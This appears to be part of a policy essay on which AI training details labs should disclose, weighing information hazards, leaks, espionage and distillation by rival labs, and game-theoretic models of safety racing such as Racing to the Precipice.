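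OpenAI and Anthropic recently made choices of this kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thought it was worth disclosing that most of the year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train, despite the competitive disadvantage.

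### A recipe, an idea or a hint

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangerous truths partly by the form they take. A data hazard is specific information, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that just showing that something is possible can encourage others to copy it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea that is already public, which saves an adversary from searching for it among many others.

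All of these occur in AI training. The code for a training run would be a data hazard, because a rival could use it directly. News that a lab had gained a lot from a longer second stage of training would be an idea hazard, because a rival would know where to put its researchers, though it would still have to work out the details. Conjecture's ban on revealing which published techniques its staff used was a defence against attention hazards.

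Bostrom also distinguishes an enemy hazard, where information strengthens somebody who may attack us, from a competitiveness hazard, where it strengthens a competitor who may intend no harm. If a rival copies a company's data filter and wins its customers, the company is harmed, but the public may just get cheaper products. The public suffers too if the rival is reckless, or if the original developer cuts its safety work to stay ahead. So a company that cites safety to justify withholding a detail should be able to explain who would do the harm, and how.

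### Who could use the detail

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay had borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws once the maker has had time to fix them.

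Shevlane and Dafoe's model has two main parts on the attackers' side. Counterfactual possession means attackers would get the knowledge even without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Absorption and application capacity is their ability to understand and use the knowledge. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

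Different kinds of published knowledge help different groups. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that came close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training.

For most training details, the most worrying reader is probably a well-funded developer a year or two behind the leaders, with plenty of chips but too few experienced researchers. A terrorist group could do little with the recipe for a frontier training run, and the leaders' closest competitors might find the same improvements on their own within months. The risk of publishing therefore depends largely on how careful the developer in between is. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about deliberate misuse, but suggest in an appendix that their model could also cover careless use.

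Defenders need a remedy and a way to distribute it. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that are harder to change. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, more often than in computer security.

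They also point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A more efficient training method is similar, since it helps people build models but offers little protection against them. An account of how safety training failed is more like a report of a software flaw, because other developers could use it to repair their own models.

Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same result, so holding back would achieve nothing. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They add that some attackers can't rebuild a model, even if the most capable ones can.

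### What outsiders could do with it

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the benefits of publication other than security. Sorting training details also requires estimating each detail's accountability value, meaning how much publishing it helps outsiders check, forecast or regulate a developer.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess risks, except where the information would increase risk or was commercially sensitive out of proportion to its benefit to society. They would still share such information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) went through the details and asked what these commitments should mean before a large training run begins.

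Security measures were the clearest case. A company could tell the public that its protections were adequate and give the specifics only to the government, since a full description would help attackers find weaknesses. Belfield was less worried about disclosing the location of computing clusters. A one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, and satellite images often reveal its power supply, so its location may not stay secret.

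Knowing when a training run starts and ends would let outside testers reserve staff, and would give schools and job centres time to prepare for a more capable model. Competitors could also use the dates to time their own releases. Belfield thought the public benefits of disclosing dates, compute and data could be substantial, but for each wrote only that companies and governments must weigh those benefits against the commercial costs.

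### Rating the details

The table below compares each detail's danger with its public value. The ratings are rough judgements of each detail on its own. "Help to a rival" covers careless developers as well as malicious ones.

| Detail | Help to a rival | Accountability value | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Low | High | A rival learns how much to spend but not how to spend it. Outsiders can separate growth in compute from better methods, and regulators can check whether a legal threshold applies. |
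| Cost | Low | Medium | Rivals can estimate it from compute. It misleads readers unless the company explains what it covers. |
| Hardware | Low | Medium | Large data centres are hard to hide, though a detailed site plan could help a saboteur. Chip counts help outsiders check a compute figure. |
| Size | Medium | Low | Rivals learn roughly what the model costs to run. Outsiders learn little about its risks. |
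| Token count | Medium | Medium | Together with size, it shows rivals how the developer balanced model and data. Regulators can use it to check reported compute. |
| Data sources | High | High | Choosing and filtering data is a large part of the recipe. Authors, test designers and biosecurity officials all have good reasons to ask what went in. |
| Architecture | High | Low | Rivals could copy the design. Outsiders mostly need to know whether people can read the model's reasoning. |
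| Training methods | High | Medium | Rivals could save months of experiments. Outside experts could spot dangerous practices. |
| Loss curves | Medium | High | Rivals can see how fast the leader is improving. Outsiders get early evidence that progress is speeding up. |
| Division of compute | Medium | Medium | The split between pretraining, later training and experiments shows rivals where the leader expects gains. Outsiders could see how much goes to safety research. |
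| Dates of runs | Low | High | Rivals could time their launches. Governments and testers could prepare. |
| Safety training | Medium | High | Other developers could copy what works. Attackers might learn how to get round it, and some methods also improve the product. |

Based on these ratings, companies should publish total compute and dates, and can reasonably keep most of the architecture secret. Data sources are the hardest case because they rate high on both danger and public value.

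Recent experiments support the high rating for danger. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This fits Sutskever's remark that training data is technology.

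However, the largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which can absorb poor text along with the good. They also think that model research mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, a benefit they could not measure with small runs. Their results therefore do not establish that architecture is safe to publish.

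Outsiders don't always need the full list of sources. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. A company could publish the amount of overlap without publishing the data. It could also state whether the data included biological sequences. Belfield wanted governments to know this because such data might give a model dangerous abilities. Copyright holders are harder to satisfy because they need to know which works the company used.

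Partial information about cost may mislead more than a fuller account would. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that a company can make a model look cheap by leaving out discarded versions or the larger model it learned from, and they criticise DeepSeek's well-known cost figure on these grounds. A higher cost also doesn't always mean more compute, because text written by people is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-generated text is cheap but takes a lot. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that auditors could check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.

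### What a figure of 10^26 FLOP gives away

Suppose a developer announces that it used 10^26 FLOP to train a model and discloses nothing else. If pretraining accounted for all of it, the rule of thumb gives

6 × parameters × tokens = 10^26

This is one equation with two unknowns, so a rival has to guess something to get further. One natural guess is 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to be roughly the best use of a fixed training budget when they built a model called Chinchilla. If *N* is the number of parameters, then

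6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² = 10^26

and *N* comes to about 0.91 trillion parameters, with about 18 trillion tokens.

But the rival can't know whether the developer kept to this ratio. Developers often train a smaller model on much more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the recommended ratio. At that upper limit of 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same 10^26 FLOP would produce a model with 91 billion parameters trained on about 183 trillion tokens. So the rival's estimate of the model's size could be ten times too high, and its estimate of the data ten times too low.

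The estimate also depends on other unknowns. If the model used only one in eight of its parameters for each token, it would have 7.3 trillion parameters in total, rather than 0.91 trillion. backslashN also noted that Anthropic's compute figure includes later training. If half of the 10^26 FLOP went on later training, the 20-to-1 ratio would give about 0.65 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens.

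The rival does learn roughly what the run cost. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That might help a company decide whether it could afford to compete, but it would not help its engineers design the model. Anthropic revealed even less, since it published only an upper limit.

### When harmless details add up

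But Anthropic's rivals knew more than that upper limit. McCandlish said that models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier, and anyone can test a released Claude model. A competitor that had spent 3 × 10^26 FLOP to get similar results could infer that a method at least three times as efficient exists. It wouldn't know whether the gain came from data, architecture or later training, but it would have good reason to keep looking. This inference requires both the compute limit and the test scores, which together amount to the kind of demonstration Bostrom warned about.

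Loss curves can help identify which stage of training improved a model. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. If a finished model improves greatly while its pretraining loss hardly changes, most of the improvement must have come after pretraining.

In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from this that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Even if Mowshowitz was right, the inference probably did OpenAI little harm, because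 the period was over and the whole industry already knew about reasoning models.

The newer part of the curve is more sensitive because it shows competitors that something in OpenAI's pretraining changed, and roughly when. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

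If OpenAI also published the compute behind each model, competitors could begin to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods. Under the relation that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, cutting loss by 11% takes ten times as much compute. If a developer achieved that cut after only doubling its compute, better methods or data must have supplied the remaining factor of five. The relation may differ for a 2026 model, but a competitor could measure it on its own models. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that laboratories long treated loss curves as their most sensitive research data, and such estimates help explain why.

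Unfortunately, regulators need these same combinations. Belfield proposed comparing the length of a run, its compute, the size of its dataset and the company's forecast of the model's abilities, because the figures should roughly fit together. Suppose a company reports 10^26 FLOP, 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the reported total. The company may have used the rest for later training, or it may have made a mistake, but a regulator would know to ask about the difference.

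Because training figures overlap, a regulator can use some of them to catch a false one, but a rival can also use them to work out a missing one. To decide safely whether to publish a detail, a company therefore has to consider what it has already published, what has leaked, and what anyone can measure by using the model. This is one reason to give a government all the figures and the public only some, although people who can see only one or two figures then have to trust the government's checks.

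### Who should do the sorting

Any list of useful details reflects what people already know to ask about, and Cotra objects that the most important answer may be to a question nobody has thought of. Danger ratings have a similar weakness. Some people argued that GPT-2 posed little threat because users could not easily direct what it wrote, but researchers later began to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise judging a whole line of research by what it may lead to, rather than each paper by its present limits.

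Regularly revising the classifications would help with details that become dangerous over time. It would do less for Cotra's problem, because outsiders can't ask to reclassify a detail they have never heard of. This is a good reason to let some outside researchers explore the details without a fixed list of questions, even if the public sees only a sorted selection.

The other worry is that companies would sort the details to suit themselves. The Seoul commitments leave room for this. They exempt commercially sensitive information when disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they don't say who decides that. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, for recommending that developers leave discarded versions out of their compute totals. A company could follow that advice and publish an honest figure that omitted much of the compute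 it used.

Withheld evidence can also be hard to notice, because a report with no blacked-out passages can still rely on evidence that readers can't check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring.

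Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from access to secrets. The warning applies to officials as well as companies. It is a strong reason not to let companies do the sorting, but it doesn't show that sorting is worse than total secrecy, under which companies already decide everything. Outsiders could set the categories and require a company to give a reason for each detail it withheld, much as Casper and colleagues want developers to justify each exemption in their accounts.

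Sorting can also give away information that total secrecy would protect. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Rivals learn little from one more refusal by a company that publishes nothing about training, but if a company publishes its loss curve every year and then stops, they will suspect a breakthrough. Companies could avoid this by fixing the categories in advance and applying them to every model, but then they would have to publish the curve even when it showed something they badly wanted to hide.

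## Whether secrecy keeps training knowledge from rival states or only from the public

Withholding a training method protects nobody if rivals already have it. A foreign state or its companies might break into a developer's systems, recruit an employee, learn from a supplier or work the method out themselves. They can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without finding out how its developer trained it.

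### Break-ins and careless leaks

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers designed models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told its staff and board that spring, but the public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from The New York Times. In the meantime, OpenAI cited safety as a reason for withholding GPT-4's training details.

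The case is evidence of weak security, but nobody has shown that the information reached a competitor. It also shows that an outsider could learn things about OpenAI's methods that lawmakers could not, and that the company could keep the incident quiet for more than a year.

Carelessness can reveal as much as hacking can. Delaney and Acharya also describe a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Contractors who prepare training data can also leak information, because they need to know what a developer is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of these contractors, had left instructions for clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. There is no public evidence that a foreign developer used either leak.

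### How secure the companies are

The research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a company could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- SL3: criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations.

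Google stated in its documentation that Gemini 2.5 was "aligned with RAND SL2". Delaney and Acharya thought in August 2025 that it was impossible to say exactly which level each company had reached. If Google was typical, a competent intelligence service could probably have stolen a frontier model that year. Companies may have improved since then, but Delaney and Acharya doubted that competition alone would take them to SL5. They thought SL5 would cost any single company too much, and that working on isolated networks would slow research and put off recruits.

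Training methods are harder to protect than weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a company can watch for that much data leaving its network. A one-page description of a better training method takes up only a few thousand bytes, and an employee can remember it. A company could therefore reach a high level on RAND's security scale for model weights and still fail to keep its methods secret.

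### Employees who take secrets with them

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He took thousands of pages about the chips, data centres and software that Google used to train large models. In 2023 he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, and prosecutors said its documents included plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026).

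A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The following month the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

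The case suggests that spying on AI companies would be easy, though it is poor evidence that Beijing runs spies inside them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of Ding's thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet they yielded thousands of pages. A trained agent would presumably do better, and the public hears only about thieves who get caught. But prosecutors described only a plan to copy Google's platform, and turning stolen documents into a working system takes a lot of skill and hardware.

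Most knowledge that people take to new jobs moves legally. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, Chinese talent programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space to bring their knowledge to China, and Ding had prepared an application to one. A researcher who accepts such an offer may pass on that knowledge without ever copying a file. Hiring probably spreads methods faster among American companies, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But no public study measures how much any of this has helped Chinese developers.

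### Copying a model through its answers

The largest accusations by far involve distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

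Later counts were much higher. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's September report. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column shows daily averages.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
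| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

By these figures, DeepSeek's average daily traffic in that fortnight was more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

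In September the US government went further than Anthropic. The NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese developers. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot at the end of the month.

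According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, which defends the practice more than it denies it. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Beijing had already accused American firms in July of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

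Distillation requires access to the finished model but not its training details, so a rival can learn from its answers whether or not the developer has published the model's architecture or data mix. Companies can defend against distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding a model's written reasoning or delaying its release, but withholding a compute total doesn't help.

Distillation also keeps the copier behind, because copying can't start until a model is released. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Delaney and Acharya make the same point about theft, arguing that a country has to steal models before their release if it wants to match the leaders rather than follow closely behind.

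### How much the copying explains

If distillation accounts for most Chinese progress, Chinese developers may know much less about training than their models suggest, and the withheld methods may still be secret. Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a law and policy site, published the more modest conclusion that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

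The published counts can't settle this. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens in total, and even ten billion would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training. DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples, most from its own reasoning model, R1, were enough to make much smaller models good at reasoning.

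The agencies' evidence leaves open how DeepSeek built the original R1. The agencies list a dozen American models as ones DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but one of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out before R1, but not o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 matched.

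Dates also limit what the agencies can claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3. They said that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 23 July researchers were publicly debating whether K3 was a copy. Six weeks is probably too short to pretrain and finish a large model, so the Fable 5 data most likely went into the later stages. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained that the accusers had offered no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The agencies published their warning after that complaint, but it gives conclusions and lists of models without the supporting records.

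The accusers also have interests. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic used its February announcement to defend export controls on chips. Anthropic argued that people had wrongly taken Chinese progress as proof that the controls were failing. Anthropic's interest in the controls doesn't make its account counts false, but it is a reason to be more careful with its claim about what they explain.

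### How long a secret lasts

Epoch AI has measured how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed model. In November 2024 it put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, using an index that combines many tests, it found an average lag of about three months. That figure includes American open models, such as Meta's. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models of all kinds had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

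A more recent case fits that range. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned at the end of September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so Z.ai caught up within about six months on an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Simple distillation of Mythos Preview is a less obvious explanation because Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, but Z.ai could have learned from other American models.

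These lags are measured from the date a company announces a model. Kokotajlo guesses that companies have a capability three to nine months before they announce it. Adding that to the seven-month average would mean roughly 10 to 16 months pass between an American company first having a capability and a Chinese company matching it.

The lag in capabilities is only a rough guide to how long a method stays secret. A follower with too few chips may know the method long before it can use it, so the lag can overestimate how long the secret lasted. The lag can also be an underestimate, because a follower may match the results through distillation without ever learning the method.

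OpenAI's o1 is a better test because the public knows more about what OpenAI revealed. The company released a preview on 12 September 2024 and announced that o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. It also published graphs showing that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It withheld the procedure and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, so in Bostrom's terms it disclosed the idea but not the data. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

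Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek worked out the rest for itself. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, with a report describing a broadly similar approach, which suggests that several teams could get from OpenAI's hint to a working method. In reviewer correspondence published with their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers said that the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the web pages used for pretraining contained some AI-generated text. A leak to both companies would also explain the timing, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

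Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its procedure. Within days, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles. This was far easier than building R1, so comparing how long the two projects took exaggerates the effect of secrecy. Still, the comparison suggests that keeping a method secret can delay rivals by a few months even when they know the general idea.

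### Spies have other means and citizens do not

Kokotajlo's claim that secrecy would hide an AGI project mainly from Americans depends on foreign governments having more ways to find out about it than the public does. A foreign government can pay hackers, recruit staff and ask its own laboratories to reconstruct a method, while a voter or state legislator can only read what companies publish. Delaney and Acharya describe a similar imbalance at today's companies, where the public cannot see the models that adversaries most want to steal and policymakers are "flying blind". They propose tighter security and mandatory reports to the government, which would still leave the methods unpublished.

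Defenders of secrecy can accept that spies will get some of the information and still object to publishing all of it. Publishing a method gives it to every developer on the same day, with the company's assurance that it works. A spy may have to search thousands of pages for the method, may get only half of it, and then has to pass it to a company that can use it. A second-tier American developer or a company in a country with weak intelligence services may have no spies.

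A delay also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If methods improve threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a six-month lead is worth about 1.7 times as much compute. If they improve tenfold each year, it is worth about 3.2 times as much. Six months of progress was worth about seven times as much after February 2026 as before, at the rates Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

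But this shows only that the leader would be further ahead after six months. It would still have the same six months for safety work, and would get more done in them only if AI can speed up that work too. The delay may also shrink, because a rival with capable AI agents can run more experiments and rediscover a method sooner.

Each argument is right about different training details. Secrecy about a compute total barely delays rivals, and it denies the public a figure it can't get elsewhere. The o1 case suggests that secrecy about training methods delays rivals by months. Withholding a method for years is harder to justify, unless its developer has also concealed that the method exists.

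### Telling a leak from a rediscovery

American efforts to block distillation are an unintended test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote an April 2026 memo on distillation, predicted that developers who depend on it would struggle as American companies got better at stopping it. In October Anthropic announced that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data to collect. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, and other American companies take similar steps, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. If they keep pace, their developers must know more about training than the agencies believe. Changes in chip supply could also produce either result, so researchers would need to account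 for them.

In older cases, comparing training methods would help show whether one lab copied another. Teams that solve a problem separately usually make different arbitrary choices, whereas a copy tends to keep the original's. DeepSeek has described how it trained R1, but OpenAI has not done the same for o1. OpenAI's procedure is now more than two years old, and publishing it would let outsiders check whether the two methods share more than the idea OpenAI announced.

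## Whether published training figures speed up the race or calm it

A published figure can change a rival's behaviour even if it gives the rival nothing to copy. A company that sees a competitor's pretraining loss falling quickly may cut its own safety testing to catch up, while one that finds it has a comfortable lead may take longer over testing. Bostrom worried mostly that openness would narrow the leader's advantage. With two colleagues, he also studied what happens when competitors simply know how strong their rivals are.

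### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

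The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ, the upper limit of teams' capabilities, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions gains a team one point. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does if they range from 0 to 1.

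Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own. For two teams, the safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

| What the teams know | Equilibrium safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / 2*e* |
| Their own capability *c* only | *c* / (1 + *e*) |
| Both capabilities | The leader chooses Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead in capability |

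Suppose neither team knows anything, both choose safety level *s*, and one then lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/µ = 1/2, which gives *s* = µ/(2*e*).

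If teams know only their own capabilities, the stronger ones take more safety precautions because they will probably win the race without skipping them.

When both capabilities are public, the weaker team has to decide whether to overtake. To beat a leader with safety *s*, it must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the weaker team has a reason to overtake.

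### A worked example

When µ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams that know neither team's capability choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3, or 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and the average risk over all possible leads is 5/12, or 42%.

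Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%. If both numbers are public, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.2 and lowers its safety level to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.4, publishing both numbers removes the risk, because the stronger team sees that its lead is 1.1 and takes full precautions. Without publication, the risk would still be 25%.

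Knowing each other's capabilities makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. In this example, the harm outweighs the benefit on average because the teams are more often close than both weak. When capabilities are private, the winner takes a large risk only if both teams are weak, but when they are public, it does so whenever the teams are close. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

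Other settings give different answers. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* produce these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but companies can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues justified including it by pointing out that nobody in 2013 knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today developers can predict a model's loss before they finish training it. A company deciding whether to publish is choosing between the last two columns, where the case for secrecy is much weaker. Publication makes two bitter rivals somewhat less safe when µ is 2, makes milder rivals safer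 when µ is 1, and makes almost no difference among five teams.

### When luck can decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but made the result uncertain. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, then the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

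exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows without limit the state with the higher *k* always wins, the case Armstrong and colleagues studied. Suppose two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% when *m* = 20 but only to 55% when *m* = 2, so it has much less reason to take the risk when *m* = 2.

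Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier paper that states are at least as safe when they don't know their own capability. They also find that public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness and enmity are high, but is safer in less decisive races. In the example they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the change comes at *m* = 6.

This is because rivals that know they are level respond strongly to decisiveness. The model's equations imply that if enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. That is 0.1 at *m* = 20, 0.5 at *m* = 4 and full safety at *m* = 2. States that know only their own capability adjust much less, because a weak one still fears that it is behind.

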